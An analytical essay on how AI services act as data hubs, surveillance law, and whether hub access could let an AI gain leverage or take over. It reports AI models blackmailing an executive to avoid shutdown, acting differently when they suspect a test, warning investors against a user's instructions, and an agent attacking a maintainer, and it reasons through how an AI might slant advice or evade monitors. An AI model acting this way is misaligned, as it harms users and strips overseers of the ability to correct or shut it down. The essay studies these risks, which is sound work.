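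Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending and the appeals ruling stood when he wrote on November 20.

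## What AI systems and their operators can already observe

Intelligence agencies use models like Claude to analyse data they already have. The companies that run these models also receive a lot of data, because people type it in, upload it or let an AI agent fetch it.

### How far AI services are hubs

In September 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). An OpenAI study found that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had 700 million weekly users. That is almost 50 times as many messages as SWIFT carries in a day.

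Businesses send other kinds of data. OpenAI says it has more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. A programmer who uses a coding agent may show it most of her employer's source code, and a lawyer may upload a contract that the other side hasn't seen yet. An agent that manages appointments may need to read its user's mailbox, including messages from people who have never used the service. This resembles incidental collection under Section 702.

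Agents can also weaken the protection of end-to-end encryption. If a woman lets an agent read the encrypted chats on her phone, and the agent's model runs in the AI company's data center, the company receives readable text that the messaging service could not have handed over.

The largest AI services are therefore hubs in that an unusually large share of people's questions and documents passes through them. But their users can leave more easily than SWIFT's. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, while a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude even if her friends don't. She can also run an open-weight model on her own computer, where no AI company sees what she types. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

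### What the model, the company and a government can each see

Suppose the missile-parts dealer in Istanbul asks a chatbot to translate a customer's email on Monday, reword an invoice on Wednesday and explain the export rules for an alloy on Friday.

The model receives each request in a separate session. It may be handling a million conversations at once, but in each one it has no record of the others unless other software supplies it. Each of the dealer's requests therefore looks like an ordinary question from an unknown user.

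Since April 2025, ChatGPT's memory feature has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, and Anthropic and Google have added similar features. With memory on, the model could connect the invoice to the alloy, but it still couldn't connect the dealer to a customer who uses the same chatbot from another account. Companies also train new models on some users' conversations, and a model occasionally memorises a passage, but this is a very unreliable way to find out what one person said.

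The company can view all three requests together with the dealer's email address, payment details and internet address, and compare them with other customers' activity. How far back it can look depends on how long it keeps the data. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed it to train on them. Anthropic also keeps conversations that its systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, even if the user deletes them. A harmless chat flagged by mistake can therefore be kept longer, just as a message in the SWIFT program is kept longer once someone opens it.

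Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company discards their prompts and the model's replies after each response. The company can still check the text automatically as it passes, much as GCHQ's strong-selector process does, but it can't look up earlier prompts. Other customers reach a model through a cloud provider. Amazon says that the companies whose models it sells cannot see its customers' prompts, so the company that trained a model doesn't always have access to the data.

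Staff at AI companies often study usage without reading conversations. Anthropic described one system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups that include enough different users. An early run revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets some staff trace a group back to its accounts. So the limit on what staff see is mostly a company rule, which the company could change while it still has the conversations.

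Users may not know how many people can read what they write. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations and that OpenAI misled them about this. No court has yet tested the claim.

A government usually sees none of this directly and has to demand it from the company. But it can combine sources that no single company has. With the right legal authority, it could get the dealer's chats from OpenAI and his email from Google, then compare both with calls it had intercepted abroad.

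### What companies have found in their own traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people who misuse their models, and these reports are the best public evidence of what an AI company can learn from its position. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025.

In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool would search Western social media for calls to protest and send reports to the Chinese authorities. Its makers had good reason to keep it quiet, but OpenAI learned about it because one of them wanted help with the code. OpenAI banned the accounts, though this probably didn't disable the tool, which seemed to run at least partly on an open-weight model from Meta.

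A year later OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics abroad. The user described a scheme to fake a dissident's death with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and OpenAI's investigators found that false rumours of the death had circulated online in 2023. An intelligence agency would normally have to recruit a source or break into a computer to get internal reports like these, but here the user pasted them into an American company's website.

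Anthropic's best-known misuse case shows that the company can observe much more than the model can. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign by comparing activity across sessions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

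That warning was probably useful to any victims that hadn't noticed the intrusion, though Anthropic's account doesn't show how soon they would have found it themselves. All these cases have the same bias as the intelligence agencies' success stories, because the companies choose what to publish and nobody knows how many careful users they miss.

An AI company can have the relevant data, detect a possible threat in it, and still fail to report it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the Canadian police, but managers decided against it because they did not see a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that the shooter had opened a second account, and said that under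 its new rules it would have reported the first one. The police already knew the shooter from earlier calls about mental health, so it is uncertain what a tip would have changed.

### What Anthropic learned about its Chinese rivals

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and American companies forbid competitors from doing it with their models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done so using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for accounts with the same payment methods, similar prompts and coordinated timing. It traced some of them to individual researchers.

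Anthropic also learned what its rivals were working on. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, which suggests that the company was training its own model to avoid such subjects. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within a day. Companies normally find it very difficult to learn this much about a competitor's research.

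NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published in September, describes the same practice. It names the three companies Anthropic named and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they used resellers that disguise who is sending requests, and switched automatically to another route when an AI company blocked one. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into believing it was a MiniMax product.

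The agencies do not explain where their evidence came from. Much of it concerns which models each company queried and for what purpose, and the American AI companies were in the best position to know that. The agencies also make mistakes. They write that DeepSeek took data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after the first versions of both DeepSeek models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wasn't out during the period they give. China dismissed the accusations, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese competitors. Still, Anthropic's account of its own traffic is fairly specific, and the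 basic claim is probably right.

The agencies recommended that AI companies watch for suspicious patterns, share what they find with each other, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses would let a company act on what it knows without revealing it, since a rival might not notice that its training data had become slightly worse. But an honest customer who was wrongly suspected could also get bad answers and never find out why.

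Exposure doesn't seem to have stopped the practice. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026, but the agencies say Moonshot also took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released later that year. Anthropic could see what Moonshot was doing and close its accounts, but this gave it only limited power because Moonshot could keep opening new ones.

### Court orders and warrants

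A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025). According to VentureBeat, the order covered free and most paying users but exempted customers with zero-retention contracts and users of ChatGPT's versions for large businesses and universities. Until the court ended the duty to keep new chats that September, OpenAI accumulated conversations that users thought they had erased.

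The publishers also wanted to read a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but in January 2026 a judge ordered it to produce them all, according to the National Law Review (2026). Two months later, the court ordered it to hand over another 88 million logs of the model's outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI removes names and other identifying details from the 20 million conversations before handing them over. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that some users would still be identifiable, especially those who mentioned their job and city. The court does restrict who can see the chats and how they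 can use them.

In lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

Police can also demand chats, and they sometimes use a prompt to identify the person who typed it. In 2025, federal agents knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by his username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), prosecutors then got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt. The search resembles those of Tempora for someone with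 no known identifier, but a judge approved it and the clue was much more distinctive. As of May 2026, no federal court had issued a binding decision on whether such warrants are constitutional.

In *Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models**, the worry is that such requests will grow.

OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, so it could presumably list everyone who had typed a similar prompt. Google began complying with warrants for every phone near a crime scene, and such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could similarly protect its users by keeping less data.

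Pfefferkorn also notes that OpenAI receives very few government demands for a company of its size, and requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing what users wrote. The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is less clear and also mentions subpoenas, though the FBI got a warrant when it wanted a suspect's prompts.

### Whether Section 702 reaches AI companies

Section 702 lets the NSA demand messages only from an "electronic communication service provider". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the original definition covered telecommunications carriers, providers of electronic communication services or remote computing services, and other communications companies with access to messages. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that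 people use to send or store communications, with exceptions for homes, restaurants and a few other kinds of place.

Congress broadened the definition, apparently because the surveillance court had ruled that one company fell outside it. Critics warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center that the new definition could cover almost any American business. The Department of Justice (2024) promised to apply it only to the type of company in that case, and said there are very few of them. It named them only in a classified appendix, so outsiders can't check whether any of them runs AI models.

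The new wording may not matter much for AI companies, because the old definition probably covered them already. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies provide electronic communication services, remote computing services or both under the law that governs police access to stored messages. Lawyers on a panel described by Perkins Coie thought this was likely for many chatbots. Section 702 takes its definitions of both services from the same body of law. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network, which reasonably describes ChatGPT.

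A company could still challenge a directive. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a challenge is more likely to succeed if the service doesn't help its users send or receive communications. An AI company could argue that its service doesn't, because no other person takes part in a chat with a model, but this argument seems weak because courts have treated visits to websites as communications for more than 20 years. A company that had no directive when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 might do better by arguing that the government can no longer serve a new one.

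No public document shows that the NSA has used Section 702 to get conversations from OpenAI or Anthropic, but directives are secret. Google and Microsoft were PRISM companies long before they offered chatbots.

### How an AI company compares with SWIFT and Google

| | SWIFT | Google's email service | An AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Payment instructions | Messages between people | Conversations, code, documents and whatever agents read |
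| Alternatives for users | Few | Many | Many, including models they run themselves |
| What the operator can do to a user | Disconnect a bank | Close an account | Close an account, refuse a request or change the answers |
| How the US government gets the data | Subpoena, with EU approval for European data | Warrant or Section 702 directive | Warrant and probably a Section 702 directive |

An AI company's data are broader than SWIFT's but less reliable. A payment message moves real money, so senders have a strong reason to get the details right. Someone who asks a chatbot how to smuggle missile parts might be a smuggler, a novelist or a customs officer. But an AI company may learn of a plan earlier, because people often describe plans to a chatbot before they act, and a payment record exists only once someone has decided to pay.

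Email shows both sides of a relationship, so an analyst can work outwards from one suspect to his contacts. A log of someone's chats with an AI mostly shows that person's side, though the difference shrinks when he gives an AI agent access to his mailbox.

AI companies are also much better placed to analyse what they receive. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Reading them all would cost $1.25 million a day, at the 500 tokens per message and $1 per million tokens assumed earlier. OpenAI would pay less because it owns the model and could use a small, cheap one to choose which messages to examine more closely. The Treasury has never been allowed to search its SWIFT records this way, and the NSA would first have to collect the messages.

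Foreign governments have less control over this data than over SWIFT's. If an American AI company stores a German user's chats in the United States, no agreement like the one on SWIFT requires Europol to check a US government request for them.

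## Whether access to a hub would give an AI decisive power

For now, an AI company can see far more of its users' data than any one copy of its model can. The argument that access to a hub would give an AI decisive power assumes that this gap will shrink. It also assumes that an AI would gain much more leverage from what it read than the United States and Britain seem to have gained from SWIFT records and intercepted email.

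### The argument in five premises

The argument combines ideas that usually appear separately in writing about AI takeover. Its premises are:

1. AI systems will operate at hubs, such as large AI services, email providers and payment networks.
2. They will be able to read what passes through these hubs and combine it.
3. They will be able to analyse all of it, including the large majority that nobody has time to read today.
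4. What they learn will give them leverage over people and institutions.
5. They will be able to use this leverage repeatedly without losing their access.

The best-known account of AI takeover is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of one chapter for a reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that takes over most of the work of improving itself and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly.

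Access to a hub would help with at least two of the items on Bostrom's list, though it is not on the list itself. An AI that read its opponents' messages could plan around them, and it would know what each person wanted or feared. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* adds that an AI could be patient, building trust over decades while people came to depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions. People would put such an AI in hubs themselves, so it would not have to break in.

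Bostrom also answers the point that powerful states have not tried to conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he thinks many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an AI. One is caution. Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. An AI whose goals made a second billion dollars as valuable as the first would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it at slightly better odds.

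Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but doesn't control what mice do.

If an AI had all six superpowers, it could probably gain decisive power without starting at a hub, since it could hack its way into one. So the five premises matter most for an AI that falls well short of this, such as one that can do the work of 100,000 good analysts but plans no better than a talented human strategist. Such an AI would need the hub to make up for much of what it lacks.

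Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises would underestimate the chance that all of them are true, because a more capable AI would make most of them more likely at the same time. For example, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true, multiplying would give about 17% (0.7^5), but that calculation assumes the premises are independent.

### Whether AIs will hold hub positions

The first premise is already partly true, because the largest AI services are hubs and intelligence agencies use models to analyse what they collect. But a model can work at a hub without controlling it. For example, a bank could use a model to check payments for fraud without letting it search old payments or send messages. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the blackmail experiments described below, told VentureBeat in 2025 that permission barriers largely kept the AI systems of the time from taking harmful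 actions like those in the tests.

These barriers may not last, since an agent that has to ask before every step saves its user very little work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) noted that developers were giving agents more tools and more permission to act without human input. Some AIs will therefore probably have broad access at some hubs.

An AI would need more than access to one hub to dominate all rivals. SWIFT, Google and OpenAI each hold different data, and an AI inside one of them can't see the others' data. Copies of one model might work at several hubs, but they would need a way to share what they learned, and competing companies would often use different models. A single AI with access to data from most of the world's hubs is possible but much more speculative.

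### Encryption and the December 2026 announcement

Encryption would hide most of the content from an AI tapping a cable, as it does from GCHQ. To read that content, the AI would have to break the encryption or work somewhere that holds readable text, such as an email provider or an AI company.

Breaking encryption has begun to look more realistic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

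The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so organisations will need to replace the affected algorithms. The companies told the US government before the announcement, did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The government's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are unaffected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement was partly meant to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

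This is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses that human cryptographers had missed. It is much weaker evidence that an AI at a hub could read everything passing through, because outsiders haven't been told how much computing an attack would take. If decrypting one conversation took a large data center a month, the attack would be very useful for spying on a foreign minister but far too slow to decrypt all the traffic on a cable.

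Organisations can also switch to safer algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. In a July comment quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the internet was already replacing its old algorithms and researchers could use AI to test the new ones. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. The attack on HAWK shows that the new algorithms can fail too, although HAWK was only a candidate standard.

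Switching to a safer system does not protect messages that someone has already copied. Suppose an agency stored a diplomat's encrypted emails in 2024 and later learned how to break the encryption algorithm. It could then read those emails even if she had since switched. The old emails would be more useful for finding an old scandal than for learning what she plans to do next week.

An AI that found a weakness like this and told nobody would have an advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI gave up by reporting the ones they found. But the two companies found them at around the same time, which suggests the advantage might not last long.

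### Whether one system could combine the data

A chatbot that helps the missile-parts dealer with his invoice can't see his other requests unless other software supplies them. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could quietly build files on its users. The objection is weaker for an AI that the company uses to check conversations for misuse, because that system needs to compare many accounts and so could see almost as much as the company itself.

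Even that system couldn't look up the earlier prompts of customers with zero-retention contracts, and it would have no data from people who use a competitor or run a model on their own computer. The second premise is therefore plausible for the readable data of one large company, but doubtful for the world's communications as a whole.

### Finding leverage is easier than finding terrorists

The third premise is probably the strongest, because language models can do much of the reading that the NSA and GCHQ had too few people to do. False alarms would also be less of a problem for an AI seeking leverage over a known person, such as a finance minister, than for an agency that has to pick a few hundred unknown terrorists out of millions of people.

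If an AI at an email provider monitored 10,000 senior officials, and each sent or received 100 emails a day, it would have a million emails to read daily. Reading them would cost about $500 a day at the prices assumed earlier. A detailed study of each official, at $100 each, would add a total of $1 million. Many companies could afford this, and an AI with access to its operator's computers could do the same work on them.

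Knowing which facts matter would be harder. An affair might end one politician's career but not affect another's. A model could make an informed guess from years of a person's email, but it would get very little feedback, because the only real test is to use the information and see what happens.

### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that an AI might try to use private information as leverage comes from experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies, where the models could read company email and act on their own (VentureBeat and Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

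In one test, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the model would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude sent the executive a message threatening to tell his wife and the board about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other models often did much the same:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
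| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

At least one other model probably had a lower rate than DeepSeek. Nolan calls DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but VentureBeat gives a range that starts at 65%.

In variations of the test, models sometimes resorted to blackmail even when the newer model replacing them had the same goal, so being replaced would not have set back their assigned work. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. This difference is worrying, but the researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached, so something else about the runs could explain part of it.

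The set-up was very artificial. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer other options, such as talking to someone else at the company. They also left out safeguards such as having a person or a second model check what the first model sent. They had not seen this behaviour in real use.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute criticise studies of AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields relied on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and were too quick to describe what they saw in human terms. They mention a blackmail test as one example. The criticism applies well to the threatening messages that newspapers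 quoted, but less well to a comparison of 16 models that reports rates and changes one condition at a time.

Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish a model's propensity to do something from its capability to do it. The blackmail experiments measured propensity, but they could not test whether the threats would have worked, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might have cancelled the shutdown, but he might also have confessed to his wife or switched the model off sooner. So the experiments are decent evidence that some models would have tried to get leverage from what they read, but almost no evidence of how much they would have gained.

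The model also needed only a few emails from one company, so access to a hub would have added nothing to this threat.

### Newer models and real cases

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in the original test. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of it resisting similar temptations, but this only reduced misbehaviour in blackmail and two related tests from 22% to 15%. Adding reasons for resisting to the examples brought the rate down to 3%. Anthropic got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Those conversations were very different from the tests, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass them.

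A perfect score on one well-known test is only limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also admits that its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Lynch and colleagues found newer models from several companies using private information in a different way. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of a founder who was closing his start-up. It found records indicating that he had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding this from investors. GPT-5.5 passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Later, after he had told it to take no further action, it warned investors not to rely on the figures he had sent them.

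Although many people would approve of that warning, the model used what it read on its user's computer to change what other people did, against his instructions and without threatening anyone. The researchers were searching for failures, so the case does not show how common such behavior is. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, although it might have suspected one without writing that down.

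There has also been at least one real case, in 2026, when an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered some code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. A maintainer named Shambaugh rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. According to PC Gamer, it had searched the open internet for information about him, so it didn't need a hub either. Shambaugh publicised the episode, and the attack mostly drew attention to the agent's own behaviour. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the person who had set up the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment.

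Governments probably gain more from quietly knowing what the other side wants than from blackmail, and the same may be true of an AI. An AI could also influence people through the service they use. GCHQ could read what G20 delegates wrote, but it did not write their briefings. An AI assistant that knows a minister is worried about losing her seat could give slightly more space to the arguments most likely to persuade her. There is no well-documented case of an AI doing this for its own purposes, but slightly slanted advice would be hard to notice, so the absence of cases isn't strong evidence that it can't work. The ability to slant advice is the best reason to think that an AI could get more leverage than an intelligence agency from the same information.

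### Whether an AI could keep using what it knows

An AI that used a secret would risk losing its source, just as a government does. This helps explain why blackmail is likely to appear in a shutdown test. The model in the test was going to lose its access at 5 p.m. anyway, so it had almost nothing to lose by making a risky threat. An AI that hoped to gain power over many years would risk much more, so it would have good reason to avoid blackmail for as long as possible.

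Small risks also add up. If each use of a secret carried a 5% chance that the operator would find out and cut off the AI, the AI would have a 36% chance of getting through 20 uses and a 0.6% chance of getting through 100. If the risk were only 1% per use, the AI would have a 37% chance of getting through 100.

Operators can log what a model reads and sends, much as overseers at the Treasury can check every search of SWIFT data. They can also take away the model's permissions, retrain it or replace it. This could take minutes, whereas the NSA could still collect data under Section 702 for months after Congress let it lapse in June 2026. Customers can also leave an AI service more easily than banks can leave SWIFT, so an AI that was exposed could lose much of its data even if the operator did nothing. None of these measures is fully reliable, and a sufficiently capable AI might learn to avoid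 the behaviour its monitors look for.

The operator might hesitate to switch the AI off if hospitals, banks and power companies depended on it. This is close to the scenario that IAI describes. But the AI's power would then come from the harm that switching it off would cause, which is Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect. It would have that power even if it had never read a private message.

An AI would also lack legal authority, police and armed forces. In the clearest cases where data from a hub changed the outcome, a government arrested a suspect or carried out a military strike. An AI could hire or deceive people to act for it, but each of them might talk, refuse or do the job badly. More plausibly, it could influence the people who already command police and soldiers. If a defence minister got nearly all her intelligence through one AI, it could affect where she sent troops by choosing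 what to show her. Her government could reduce this risk by keeping separate intelligence sources and using models from more than one company.

### How much the historical record counts

The United States and Britain had extraordinary access to the world's messages for many years, and neither gained decisive power from it. This is some evidence against the argument that access to a hub would give an AI decisive power, but three things could explain the result even if hub knowledge were enough for domination. Laws limited what the agencies could do, their analysts could read only a tiny part of what they collected, and neither government was trying to dominate all its rivals by these means. The United States also didn't use nuclear weapons to conquer its rivals from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country that had them, though they offered a much more direct route to domination.

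Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that hub knowledge would be enough to give decisive power to an AI free to use all of it. If that were true, she might still put a 90% chance on the record we have, because the two governments were so constrained. If it were false, this record would be almost certain. She should then lower her estimate only from 20% to about 18% (0.18 / 0.98).

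The record is better evidence about claims smaller than decisive power. For example, laws and a lack of motive don't explain well why the United States failed to win over the undecided members of the Security Council before it invaded Iraq in 2003. More analysts might have helped a little, but they would not have given the United States more to offer those members.

East Germany's government had fewer legal limits and did want to dominate its own population. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. This surveillance probably helped the government stay in power for decades, together with prisons, a guarded border and Soviet troops. But the government fell within months once protests spread and Moscow declined to intervene, even though the Stasi knew a lot about the opposition. This comparison is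 imperfect too, because the Stasi's files were on paper and covered mainly one country. Still, it suggests that knowledge can strengthen a government that already has force but can't easily substitute for it.

An AI would have several large advantages over these governments. It could read nearly everything it had access to, which would remove the clearest limit on what the NSA and GCHQ could do. It might also ignore the law. Because people describe their plans to chatbots, it might learn about those plans earlier, and it could shape the advice people get.

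Other differences put the AI at a disadvantage. A government owns its agencies, whereas an AI runs on computers that somebody else can switch off. The NSA could also rely on courts to compel companies to hand over data, and on diplomats and soldiers to act on it. A government usually survives being caught spying, but people who caught an AI secretly working against them would probably try to shut it down. An AI would also face rivals with capable AIs of their own, which could search for the same secrets and help detect what it was doing.

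### Three aims that need different amounts of knowledge

An AI could want leverage for purposes much smaller than dominating the world:

| Aim | Whom it would need to influence | Knowledge from hubs | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown | One person or a few | Possibly none beyond one mailbox | Nobody else able to shut it down |
| Steering one institution | Perhaps a few dozen people | Months of their messages and documents | Their trust, or something to offer them |
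| Dominating all rivals | Thousands of people in many countries | Almost everything, and it would still not be enough | Force, or control over people who have it |

One secret about the right person might be enough to delay a shutdown. An operator can make this much harder by letting any one of several people order a shutdown. If five people could each shut the AI down and it had a 50% chance of successfully pressuring each of them, it would have about a 3% chance of stopping all five, assuming their decisions were independent.

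J. Edgar Hoover may be the closest human example. He led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, and several presidents who might have liked to replace him reportedly worried about what was in his files. He was also popular, which makes it hard to know how much the files mattered. If they mattered, they helped him keep his job and gave him some influence over politicians. He never came close to ruling the country, and he collected many of the files without anything like a modern hub.

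What an AI learned at a hub would probably help it most in steering a single institution. Suppose a central bank's committee is split five to four on an interest rate. An AI that had read the members' emails and drafts for six months might know which member was least certain and what evidence would change her mind. It could put that evidence in her next briefing. Only one vote has to change, and the AI would not need to reveal anything it knew. If it also wrote briefings for other banks and ministries, it could do this many times, though a consistent slant across thousands of briefings would give investigators more evidence to find.

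An AI would need far more than access to a hub to dominate all its rivals. Email providers and payment networks don't carry the positions of missile submarines, and governments try to keep their most sensitive systems off the public internet. An AI might learn from intercepted messages that 50 governments were preparing to disconnect it, but knowing this would not stop them. It would need to divide them, disable their weapons or make them too dependent on it to act. Information from a hub would help it divide them, but would help much less with the other two. An AI that could do all three would already have something close to Bostrom's superpowers.

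### When people direct the AI

The argument that access to a hub would give decisive power is stronger if a group of people controls the AI and already has some of what it lacks. For example, a head of government who wanted to stay in power illegally could supply police, soldiers and legal orders to companies, and the AI could do the work of analysts.

Writers who worry about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, point out that such groups have always needed many other people's cooperation. Surveillance has also relied on employees, and some have exposed it. Katharine Gun leaked the NSA's request for help spying on members of the UN Security Council, and Snowden exposed whole programs. If an operation needs 1,000 employees and each independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If an AI reduces the number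 of employees to ten, the chance falls to about 1%.

The group would also have an easier task than an AI trying to dominate the world, because it would need to control only one country, where it might already run much of the government. It would have to find and obstruct its opponents before they could organise. Models would probably be better at identifying these opponents than at finding terrorists, who are much rarer. The group's control over the people living there could be permanent, though it would not give the group power over foreign rivals.

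Executives at an AI company would be in a weaker position than a head of government. They could train the company's models to favour them, and they could read many customers' conversations, possibly including those of officials and journalists. But they would have no police, and their government could investigate them, arrest them or seize their computers. They would probably need allies in the government or the armed forces before their knowledge gave them anything like control.

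The AI might refuse to help. Restrictions built into Claude have already blocked some requests from government users. GPT-5.5's warning to investors suggests that some models might report their users, which would be a serious failure for most customers but could expose a coup. This protection is fragile because a group could look for another model or, if it controlled the model's training, try to remove the model's objections.

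A group that relied on AI in this way would also risk losing control of it. Expecting the AI to obey, the group would have to give it access to the hubs and influence over the police and soldiers, which the AI might not have been able to gain by itself. Few other people would be left to notice if the AI began pursuing its own aims.
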